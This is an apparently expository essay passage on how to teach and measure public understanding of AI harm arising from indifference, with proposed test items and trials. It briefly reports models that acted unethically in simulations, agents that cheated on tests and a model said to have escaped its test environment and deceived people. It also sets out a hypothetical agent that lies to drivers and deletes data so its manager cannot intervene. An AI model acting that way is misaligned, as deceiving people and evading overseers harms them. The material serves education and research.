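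"Just autocomplete" also leaves out the training that comes after a model learns to predict text, in which developers teach it to give answers people prefer and to complete tasks. The machine video explained only the prediction. Someone who doesn't know about the later training will struggle to see how a text predictor could pursue a goal.

Inferring that AI is harmless from its machinery alone is a mistake, but not everyone who calls AI a mere tool makes it. Experts who hold the "controllable tool" view may have good reasons to think that people will be able to keep AI in check.

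None of these experiments measured that inference directly. Chen and colleagues did not ask how dangerous people thought language models were. They found that people who watched the machine video felt more positive about the models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale), and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Both results are consistent with over-correction, but people can also feel positive about a technology because they finally understand it, and being confident that they can write a good request doesn't mean they think AI is safe.

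The closest test of whether plain wording makes people complacent is the question about loss of control in the experiment by Hou and colleagues. If it did, people who read the plain texts should have become less worried than those who read about AI in human terms, and on average they hardly did. However, the plain texts never suggested that a model was *just* anything, and the one about language models told readers that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind these models, which is unlikely to reassure them.

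A better test would randomly assign people to one of three short lessons. The first group would learn only how a model predicts the next word. The second would also learn how an agent's output can become commands that a computer carries out. The third would learn about something unrelated. Everyone would then say whether a system without feelings could do serious harm, and explain why. If the prediction lesson makes people over-correct, the first group should answer yes less often than the third. If the extra explanation prevents this, the second group should answer yes at least as often as the third.

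## Teaching with analogies and new categories

A listener who learns that a chatbot predicts words may start thinking of it as a tool instead of a person. Either idea can mislead her about an AI agent, since thinking of it as a person will lead her to look for its motives and thinking of it as a tool will lead her to expect it to do nothing until someone uses it.

A learner who miscategorises AI may have no better category to put it in. In Chi's scheme, living things respond to their surroundings and move of their own accord, while artefacts do neither. An AI agent is an artefact that responds and acts. Many of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected treat AI either as an artefact, such as a tool or search engine, or as a living thing, such as an assistant. Neither category covers something that pursues a goal, changes its plans when obstructed, and gives no weight to whatever the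 goal leaves out.

Chi thinks physics students lack a different category, one for patterns that nobody directs, such as the V that geese fly in. The factory planner, however, chose the plan that did harm, so teachers can't reuse Chi's examples for AI. They might still borrow her method of teaching the missing category before the topic that needs it.

### Teaching the category first

Slotta and Chi tried this method with electric current in *Understanding Constraint-Based Processes* (1996). Novices tend to talk about current as a substance that comes out of the battery and gets used up by the bulbs. Physicists treat it as a process in which all the free electrons in the circuit drift at once.

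The 22 undergraduates in the experiment had taken no university-level science. They first answered eight questions about simple circuits, such as whether a bulb would dim when someone added another. One group then took a computer lesson on "equilibration processes", with simulations of expanding air and diffusing liquid. The lesson taught four features of such processes, including their lack of a clear chain of cause and effect, but it never mentioned electricity. The control group read a textbook passage on gases and fluids. In a second session, both groups read the same textbook material on electricity, with the usual comparison to flowing water removed, and answered the eight questions again.

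The trained group improved by 29 percent and the control group by 8 percent. The trained students largely stopped describing current as a substance and began describing it as a process, while the control group's descriptions hardly changed. Nearly all of this change in wording came from students who had done well on a test of the training itself. Slotta (2010) described the training as "hitting them over the head". Slotta also explained that a better-known 2006 journal article reports the same dissertation research. The two publications should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

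The students' wording is weaker evidence of conceptual change than it seems, because the lesson taught them to talk about equilibrium and about many things happening at once, and the researchers then counted such talk as a sign of change. Students could have picked up the vocabulary without understanding current any better. The improved answers are harder to attribute to vocabulary alone, but they come from very few students.

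A later experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. In *Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training*, Yang, Santiago Román and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 60 engineering students to a lesson on directed and undirected processes or a lesson on the nature of science. Slotta and Chi were among the researchers, so this was not an independent test. The table shows the average scores, with effect sizes calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Students also answered questions about heat transfer before the lesson, so for that topic the table shows the average gain.

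| Topic | Trained group | Control group | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (19 questions) | 15.4 | 13.9 | 0.54 |
| Flow in tiny channels (5 questions) | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.58 |
| Heat transfer (18 questions), gain | +1.1 | +1.0 | 0.06 |

The result for tiny channels is the most encouraging, because the subject was unfamiliar to these students and both groups had the same lesson on it the day after the training. The diffusion result is less clear, because the training had used diffusion as its example of an undirected process.

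When the students explained their answers about diffusion, the trained group used the language of undirected processes in an average of 17 of 22 explanations, compared with 3 for the control group. But the trained group answered only about one and a half more multiple-choice questions correctly, so the training affected students' wording much more than their accuracy. Similarly, someone taught about indifferent machines could learn to say "indifferent" when appropriate and still misjudge the next incident she reads about.

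The lack of any effect on heat transfer should also worry anyone who teaches about AI. These students had already taken more than one course in heat transfer or related subjects. Yang and colleagues suspect that those courses got in the way, though they also say the questions may have measured understanding poorly. Most audiences have been hearing about robots for decades, so they are more like students returning to heat transfer than students meeting a new subject.

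### Are the categories fixed?

Chi supports her theory with Frank Keil's experiments on young children. Five-year-olds accept that changing a skunk's fur could turn it into a raccoon, but they deny that any change could turn a real dog into a toy. They seem to believe strongly in a boundary between animals and artefacts.

Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2008), in *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics*, argue that older learners are much more flexible than this. They applied Slotta and Chi's own method, which infers how a person categorizes a concept from her choice of words, to everyday speech, classroom talk and physicists' published writing. Physicists also moved between categories and often found it useful to reason about a process as if it were a substance.

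One of Slotta and Chi's examples supports this criticism. A student explained that a battery puts out a certain amount of electricity, which gets spread out through the bulbs, and that the amounts in the bulbs would add up to the whole. Slotta and Chi counted these phrases as evidence that the student thought of current as matter. But currents in parallel branches do add up to the total, and thinking of current as a substance is an easy way to see why.

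Gupta and colleagues use examples to show that people cross these boundaries, but they don't test whether lessons that encourage it work better. Their point still seems right about AI. An engineer may treat a system as software when she looks for a bug and as an agent when she predicts what it will try next, without being confused. A lesson that forbids listeners to think of AI as a tool would take away ideas they need, for example when they ask who is responsible for it. They only need to learn which questions they can't answer by thinking of AI as a tool.

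### From a spring to a table

Whether analogies help in teaching depends on which side of this dispute is right. Gupta and colleagues quote Slotta and Chi's advice that teachers should not try to "bridge the gap" between a misconception and the correct idea, since no gradual path leads from one basic category to another. Other physics education researchers have recommended building such a path.

A standard example is a book lying on a table. The table pushes up on the book as hard as gravity pulls it down, but many students think a table can't push. Brown and Clement interviewed 21 high school students who had not studied physics, and 14 of them said at first that the table exerts no upward force. The researchers divided these 14 into two matched groups to compare a connected series of analogies with ordinary teaching by example.

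Brown's *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies and explanatory models* describes a series of analogies for teaching that a table pushes up on a book resting on it. The teacher starts with an anchor, a case students already judge correctly, which here is a spring pushing back against a hand. Next comes a bridging analogy, an intermediate case that links the anchor to the one students resist. A book on a flexible table works well because the table bends under it like a spring. The teacher then moves to the solid table. Students who won't accept a direct comparison between the spring and the solid table may accept these two smaller steps.

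Teachers can easily guess wrong about what will work as an anchor. When researchers tested both cases, the spring worked for 80 percent of students, but a heavy dictionary held on an outstretched hand worked for only 65 percent. Students can imagine the effort of holding the dictionary, which should make it obvious that the hand pushes up. Perhaps it helps that the spring visibly rises when the hand lifts off.

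Clement (1993), in *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions*, designed lessons like this for three areas of mechanics. Brown says that research indicates bridging can be effective, but the studies were small, and his own had 40 students. The evidence for refutation texts comes from thousands of people, so a teacher who has time for only one method should probably choose a refutation text.

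The table analogy also has an advantage that many others lack. A table really is a very stiff spring, so students learn what it is doing, not just what it resembles. A good bridge to AI would likewise share a mechanism with it. A route planner and an AI agent can both compare plans by a score that leaves things out, but an anthill beside a building site has no such mechanism.

### What an analogy should carry over

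The psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory explains how people use analogies. A good analogy carries over the relations between things rather than their attributes. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, students should carry over the idea that small bodies go round a large one because it attracts them, but not the sun's heat and colour. According to Gentner, people prefer to carry over relations that fit together into a larger explanation, especially a causal one.

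Harm from indifference occurs when something pursues a goal, harming others helps it reach that goal, and the goal includes neither causing nor avoiding the harm. An analogy can fail by omitting one of these conditions or by adding an attribute that doesn't belong, such as a human motive.

One analogy compares AI to builders who flatten an anthill to make way for a road. The builders don't hate ants. They would have built the same road across an empty field, and they wouldn't make a detour to flatten another anthill. All of this carries over to AI. But because builders are people, a listener may imagine them looking down on the ants and conclude that AI will despise us, which only replaces hatred with contempt, another human motive. The analogy also rests on the assumptions that AI will be as far above people as people are above ants, and that we will have no more influence over it than ants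 have over road building. Those assumptions make catastrophe seem likely without any argument for it.

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. The story shows how a request can omit something the person took for granted. But the gold appears by magic, without anyone searching for a plan, so the story can't explain why a more capable system might do more harm. It also suggests that Midas only had to word his wish better. In Anthropic's simulated companies, some models wrote that an act was unethical and did it anyway, a problem that better wording doesn't obviously fix.

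A literal-minded genie is a worse analogy than Midas. Genies in stories often understand a wish and twist it out of spite, so the analogy may strengthen the belief that a dangerous machine must be hostile.

People usually bring up natural selection to show that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, developers who reward a system for one kind of behaviour may end up with a system that pursues something else. The parallel is real, but it explains one commonly misunderstood idea with another. Many people think that animals change because they need to, a belief that Asterhan and Resnick's students had to unlearn. Evolution also gave animals fear and aggression, so listeners may expect AI to have both. And developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, test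 a system and retrain it.

A company that pollutes a river because cleaning its waste would cost money is a better comparison than any of these. The company itself feels nothing, but it can be very capable, adapts when the rules change, and may hide the pollution if that is cheaper than stopping it. This makes it a useful example for someone who thinks that a thing without feelings can't be dangerous. However, companies consist of people, so a listener may blame greedy executives and keep the belief that harm requires someone with bad motives, or she may decide that AI is dangerous only because greedy companies build it. Her politics may also affect whether she accepts the comparison.

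The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment associated with Bostrom, is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that eventually turns everything into paperclips, including us. It is not strictly an analogy, because it is an imaginary AI that gives people no weight. It distinguishes intelligence from kindness more clearly than any of the other comparisons. But the ending is so extreme that listeners may find it absurd and reject the mechanism too, or assume that only a system with a ridiculous goal could do harm.

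The paperclip story can still help a teacher find out what a listener believes. Listeners often respond that anything so clever would realise that paperclips are pointless. Someone who says this is probably assuming that greater intelligence brings better goals. The teacher can then ask why a system that cared only about paperclips would consider them pointless.

A documented case avoids some of these problems. The OpenAI agents that coordinated their cheating on tests were pursuing a score by means nobody intended. A listener can't dismiss this as science fiction, and it involves the kind of system the lesson is about. But it also sounds like a conspiracy, and a teacher who leaves out the agents' goal will be telling a story about a robot rebellion. Since that goal was only to pass a test, listeners can learn little from this case alone about serious harm to people.

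Any analogy can mislead, but different analogies mislead in different ways, so a teacher can use one to correct another. She might ask what the polluting company has in common with a satnav that sends heavy traffic down a quiet street. Both have a goal that leaves out the people who get hurt. The common factor can't be greed or great power, because a satnav has neither.

### Has anyone tested these comparisons?

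No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these comparisons helps people understand AI risk, so the judgements above are based on structure mapping and on what is known about the public's beliefs.

The closest study measured concern about AI rather than understanding. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story made readers more concerned, and stories about an identifiable victim did so more than stories about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This doesn't show that vivid stories teach people how the harm comes about, since a vivid story about a vengeful robot might well have increased concern too.

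Some people who accept the arguments about AI risk want fewer comparisons. *Too Many Metaphors*, an online post, argues that metaphors confuse newcomers when they are the main way of presenting the danger. The usual reply is that nobody has a short, vivid explanation without analogies. Teachers might satisfy both sides by introducing the mechanism with a comparison and then explaining it directly. Comparisons still call for some caution, because the one with a close friend in Chen and colleagues' companion video also affected what viewers believed about capacities the video never mentioned.

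### From a route planner to an agent

A bridging sequence for AI should start with a system that people already understand and change one thing at a time. A route planner is a better anchor than a thermostat, which has a target but no plans to choose between. In the sequence below, the goal is always to deliver parcels as fast as possible, and only the system's abilities change.

| Step | Case | What is new |
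|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A route planner finds the quickest way for a van, which goes past a primary school just as the children arrive. | Nothing yet. The planner counts minutes, and children are not minutes. |
| First bridge | A scheduling program tries thousands of timetables for a whole fleet and keeps the fastest. It sends most of the vans past the school. | Nobody chose the street. The program found the plan itself. |
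| Second bridge | Drivers can report a dangerous street, and vans must then slow down there. The program starts giving the school route to drivers who seldom file reports. | It works around an obstacle. |
| Third bridge | The program can now send messages to drivers. It tries many and keeps the one that leads to the fastest deliveries, which tells them, falsely, that the school is closed. | It influences people with words. |
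| Target | An AI agent runs the deliveries and can use email and the company's files. It predicts that the manager will stop the school route if she sees the accident figures, so it deletes them. | It foresees what a person will do and prevents it. |

After each step, the teacher asks whether the system has begun to dislike children. Most people should say no about the route planner. If someone says yes at a later step, the teacher knows which change prompted that answer and can go back one step.

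Listeners seem most likely to see a motive in the second and third bridges, because avoiding the drivers who file many reports looks like resentment and sending a false message looks like deceit. The teacher can ask what the program would have done if the facts had been different. It would have used those drivers if they had been faster, and it would have sent a true message if that had saved more time. It would also have avoided the school if another street had been quicker, which a program that wanted to hurt children would not have done.

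A listener may object that the company should count danger to children in the score. She is right. Adding a missing concern is a remedy for indifference, so her suggestion shows that she has understood the problem. The teacher can then ask how heavily the danger should count, since the factory planner with weak care still chose the harmful plan.

Slotta and Chi would probably object that the sequence begins with a tool, so a listener may reach the end still thinking of the agent as a complicated satnav that someone can always switch off. An experiment could test whether this happens and whether bridging or category training works better for AI. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of three lessons of equal length. The first group would work through the sequence. The second would learn the features of things that pursue goals without caring, with a chess program and a polluting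 company as examples, and then read about the delivery agent. The third would read only about the delivery agent, in more detail. Everyone would then explain a new incident unrelated to vans. If Slotta and Chi are right that no gradual path exists, the first group should do no better than the third, and the second should do best.

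## Telling understanding apart from worry

To find out how people picture a dangerous AI, researchers have to ask them to explain or predict what it would do. Studies of messages about AI risk have mostly asked how worried people are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, or which policies they support.

Suppose a man leaves a public talk convinced that machines will take revenge on us, and raises his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 40 percent. A woman at the same talk learns how a machine could harm people through indifference, but she decides that engineers will probably catch such faults and lowers her estimate from 30 to 20 percent. If we judged the talk by their estimates, we would conclude that it had worked for him but not for her.

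### Estimates of the risk

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that 89 people took both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

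The survey had no control group, so some of the rise could come from answering the same question twice or from pressure to agree with the speaker. More importantly for teachers, the survey had no question about how AI would cause the catastrophe. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. During the event, Kestin had suggested that language models might be better able to interpret human goals because they learn from human data. The two experts who lowered their estimates may have found this persuasive, which would mean they had followed the discussion closely, but we can't tell from the survey.

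People also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sense of greater clarity. But confidence is weak evidence of understanding. People who watched Chen and colleagues' videos about language models also became more confident, even when their views hadn't detectably changed.

An informal poll shows that a change in someone's estimate may mean little. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of questions to about 570 Americans. In the largest round, each person gave an estimate, read one of eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity, and gave another estimate. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest kept it the same. People rated the control argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

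The poll asked whether people understood the argument, but someone who said yes may have been wrong. One of the arguments, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls "competent non-aligned agents", is close to the argument from indifference. According to this argument, people will build systems that pursue goals and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. A reader could have raised her estimate because she followed this reasoning, or because "non-aligned" sounded hostile to her.

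The best-designed of these studies asked about several kinds of harm. Critics worry that stories about extinction distract people from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats, others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

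In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, so the worry that they distract people from those harms looks exaggerated. But participants rated only what AI could do, how likely this was and how much it would matter, so someone who imagined a rebellion could have given the same ratings as someone who imagined an indifferent machine.

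### Awareness and concern

Awareness is an even looser measure. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, asked 350 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Each person then read an article or watched a video about AI risk and answered again. Awareness of AI as a possible cause increased in 52 percent of those who saw an item from The Economist and in around 30 percent of those who saw one from Fox News. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The survey again had no control group, and participants may have named AI simply because they remembered the article or video they had just seen.

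The same organisation has asked new groups its question about extinction since 2022, without showing them anything first. The share who named AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The latest survey had 300 participants, so chance alone could easily move the result by 5 points either way. They also came from Prolific, whose users differ from the public in their attitudes to AI. The post says that 34 percent isn't a very meaningful number, though the upward trend is probably real.

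The scoring matters more for studying misconceptions, because both "robots" and "computers" counted as naming AI. Someone who wrote "robots" while thinking of *The Terminator* was therefore scored as aware of the risk.

National polls have the same limitation. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked what concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. These answers show whom people would blame, but not why they think an autonomous agent would hurt anyone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry AI models will "act on their own to harm people", a phrase that could describe either a machine that wants to hurt people or one that hurts them while pursuing another goal.

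Worry about AI may not be even a rough sign of understanding it. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey by the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated their knowledge of AI and their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Self-rated knowledge did not predict average concern (a correlation of −0.06, not statistically significant). Only 11 people rated themselves as experts or as knowing nothing, so the survey provides little evidence about either group.

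Participants had also rated their own knowledge, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between such self-ratings and objective tests. The missing correlation therefore doesn't show that real understanding has no effect on worry. Field found a weak link among experts between concern and familiarity with AI safety, but that familiarity was also self-reported.

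Another result from the Clearer Thinking survey suggests that concern is partly a general feeling about AI. People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. A person's worry about superintelligence may therefore depend little on what she thinks such a system would do.

Politics can also affect how much people worry. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. It is unlikely that this difference arose because liberals learned much more about AI than conservatives did in those three years.

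### Messages that persuade

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) openly look for messages that will mobilise the public. They showed 1,063 Americans four of 18 messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. But the study measured which messages people preferred, not whether they then did anything, such as sign a petition, and a message can rank last and still be convincing. It also didn't measure what people believed after reading a message.

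A persuasive message may reinforce a misconception. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies and did not convince conservatives. The second instead described how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and deceived people. It was much more persuasive and horrified many participants.

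Participants also started mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines turn on people. Engagious points out that the script had referred to science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted this. Even so, the message could have worked partly because it made the films seem true. The published findings don't describe how participants explained the model's behaviour.

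Support for a policy is even weaker evidence of a person's mental model. In the first round of focus groups, people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. People would want an off switch just as much whether they expected AI to hate us or ignore us.

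The researchers mostly set out to measure opinion, and they succeeded. It would be a mistake to cite their results as evidence that the public understands, or misunderstands, how AI could cause harm.

### How to measure a mental model

Science educators often use a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers, called distractors, reflect common misconceptions. In *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory for Non-Experts (AICI-NE)*, Mannila, Henry and colleagues (2026) present a first draft of one for adults without training in AI. They collected misconceptions from earlier research, experts and the public, wrote questions around them, and revised the questions after trying them out. *Developing and Validating the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Concept Inventory* describes a similar test for middle-school pupils, which its developers tried with 981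 students.

The published summaries of these two tests don't mention misalignment, though individual questions may touch on it. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) lists generative AI, model evaluation and responsible use among the topics missing from another test. It also found that some of that test's questions were out of date, including one that assumed people were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. Questions about misalignment would go out of date more slowly if they described an imaginary system and its goal, then asked what the system would do.

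A right answer can hide a misconception, as it did for the pupils who compared decimals by ignoring the decimal points. Asking for an answer and then for the reason reduces this problem. It also makes lucky guesses rarer. With two possible answers and five possible reasons, a person who guesses will get both right one time in ten.

Open-ended questions can reveal beliefs that researchers didn't think to ask about. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they rejected the statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority, people wrote in 8.8 percent of the replies that AI would remain under our control. One person wrote that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion". Rating this person's worry would not have revealed the belief that a system needs emotions to have a reason to do anything. But someone has to read and classify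 every reply, and people often leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention.

Whatever the format, the test needs some cases that the lesson didn't cover, and people should take it again weeks later.

### Four questions about a water company

The following questions are about an imaginary AI system that runs a water company's pumps. It always chooses the schedule that uses the least electricity, and nothing else affects its choice.

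1. Schedule A uses 100 units of electricity and supplies everyone. Schedule B uses 99 units and leaves a hospital without water for a day. Which does the system choose?
2. On another day, schedule C uses 100 units and supplies everyone. Schedule D uses 101 units and leaves the hospital without water. Which does the system choose?
3. Scientists establish that the system is not conscious and feels nothing. Could it still choose schedule B over schedule A?
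4. The company installs a far more intelligent system that makes its choice in the same way. If it can choose only between A and B, which does it choose?

After each answer, the person picks one of five reasons:

- The system compares only how much electricity the schedules use.
- The system does not want to hurt anyone.
- The system wants to hurt the patients.
- A machine without feelings can't do serious harm.
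- An intelligent system understands that hurting people is wrong.

The correct answers are B, C, yes and B, and the correct reason for each is the one about electricity. The first two questions belong together because neither alone distinguishes indifference from both malice and kindness.

| How the person pictures the system | Harm saves electricity (A or B) | Harm costs electricity (C or D) |
|---|---|---|
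| Indifferent | B | C |
| Malicious | B | D |
| Kind | A | C |

Someone who chooses D expects the system to give up part of its goal to hurt people, which is what malice means. The schedules differ by only one unit because a mildly malicious factory planner made the same choice as an indifferent one when hurting people meant giving up too much of the goal. With a difference of only one unit, even slight malice or kindness should change the choice.

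The question about consciousness is aimed at people who think a machine must feel something to be dangerous, and the one about the more intelligent system at people who think greater intelligence makes a system kinder. In the second question, the new system can choose only between the same two schedules. Otherwise it might find a third that saves electricity and still supplies the hospital, and a person who predicted this would be right.

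The four questions state how the system chooses, so a careful reader can answer them all correctly and still believe that real AI systems will come to hate us. Because of this serious weakness, the test needs an open question that gives no goal. For example, it could say that an AI agent managing a block of flats switched off the lifts for three days, so a man who uses a wheelchair couldn't leave his home, and ask why the agent might have done this. A good answer could suggest that the agent was pursuing a goal that took no account of the man, or that it was mistaken about who lived there. An answer that makes sense only if the agent disliked him would suggest the misconception.

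Before using the questions, researchers should interview people as they answer, to check that people understand the questions as intended. Researchers should also give the questions to experts who think catastrophe is likely and to experts who think it isn't. If the two groups answer a question differently, it is measuring opinion, and researchers should drop it.

### A trial of four texts

Researchers could use a test like this to compare the main remedies directly, by randomly assigning people to read one of four texts of equal length.

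| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Explains step by step how a system scored only on income from electricity could open a dam's gates and drown swimmers, and why neither feelings nor greater intelligence would change its decision |
| Refutation | Gives the same explanation, but also states each misconception and says that it is wrong |
| Analogy | Gives the same explanation, but also compares the system to a company that pollutes a river because cleaning its waste would cost money |
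| Control | Describes the history of dams |

The important comparison is with the mechanism text, because almost any relevant text should do better than a history of dams. If the refutation text does better than the mechanism text, then stating the misconception helps, and if the analogy text does better, then the company analogy helps.

The main outcome would be the score on new cases a month later. Participants would also take the test before reading and straight afterwards, with different questions each time. If one set of questions were easier than another, scores would change regardless of what people had read. Researchers can avoid this by preparing three sets and giving them to different people in different orders.

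The number of participants depends on how small an effect the trial should be able to detect. A sensible target is *g* = 0.24, the average that Danielson and colleagues found when people read refutation texts unsupervised and outside a course. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *g*²

where *z*₁ reflects how strictly the trial guards against false positives and *z*₂ how likely it is to detect a real effect. Four groups make six pairs to compare, so each comparison should use a significance threshold of 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008, which gives *z*₁ = 2.64. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, *z*₂ = 0.84. The result is 2 × 3.48² / 0.24², or about 420 people per group. If 30 percent drop out before the last test, each group has to start with 600, for a total of 2,400.

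This assumes that the participants hold these misconceptions. Nobody knows how many people do, and if only 40 percent do, the average effect will be about 40 percent as large and the trial will need roughly six times as many people. It would be cheaper to give the first test to a larger group and enrol only people who make at least one of the errors. Some of them will have made the error by accident and will do better on the next test whatever they read, but this should happen equally in all four groups.

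Researchers should also be careful about excluding people who read carelessly. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which removed 19 percent of the people who read one text but only 3 percent of those who read another. The groups may no longer be comparable after such unequal losses. A trial can still use a reading check, but its main analysis should include everyone assigned to a text.

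The researchers should state in advance that a text succeeds if its readers do better than the control group on new cases a month later. Changes in how worried readers are should not count for or against the text, since a good one might well make some readers more worried and others less. Suppose half the participants used to dismiss the danger because machines can't hate, and now raise their estimates of the risk by 10 points, while the other half used to expect a robot rebellion and now lower theirs by 10 points. The average estimate would stay the same even though all the participants had learned something.

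The trial should still record worry, risk estimates and support for regulation, because teachers ought to know about side effects. If a text makes people much more worried without improving their explanations, that is a reason not to use it as a lesson, even if it might be useful to a campaign.

### Teaching and campaigning

Unlike a campaigner, who wants people to support something, a teacher wants them to be able to judge for themselves, and she has to accept that some will fully understand and still disagree with her. Campaigning is a normal part of democratic politics, and the same person can campaign and teach, as long as she doesn't present her campaigning as teaching.

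The two aims lead to different choices about objections. In an early round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument came with a list of objections. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later rounds, estimates went up overall. A campaigner therefore has a good reason to leave objections out. A teacher who explains only how indifference can cause harm doesn't have to cover the whole debate about catastrophe. But once she says how likely catastrophe is, she should also present the best arguments against her view.

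*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write stories about their lives as if some policy risk had come true. These stories made the risks feel closer than an ordinary written scenario did. They also shifted policy attitudes on satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations more than the scenario, though the difference on science funding was only 0.16. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI risk, but it would be easy to do. A story in which an AI system ruins the reader's life might help her follow each step from the system's goal to the harm, but it could also make the harm feel likely without giving her any reason to think it is.

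A frightened audience with a mistaken idea of the danger may support the wrong precautions. People who fear only hostile machines, for example, might be satisfied with a law against building AI that has feelings, or with a company's assurance that its product is friendly. Some people who expect a catastrophe will find the distinction between understanding and worry too fussy, since nobody checks whether the people in a burning building understand combustion before telling them to leave. That is a fair argument for issuing warnings, and anyone who believes the danger is that great should say so and give reasons, though experts disagree about whether it is.

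The same standard applies to people who want to reassure the public. An AI company is also campaigning if it teaches its customers that chatbots have no feelings and lets them conclude that chatbots are safe.

The people who give a lesson should not be the only ones to judge it. Soares gave the talk at Harvard and helped write the study of its effects. The paper discloses this and the survey was anonymous, but judging written explanations leaves more room for bias than counting answers on a scale. In the proposed trial, the people who score the explanations should have no stake in the result and not know which text each participant read. Participants in the control group should receive one of the other texts at the end, and all participants should be told that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.
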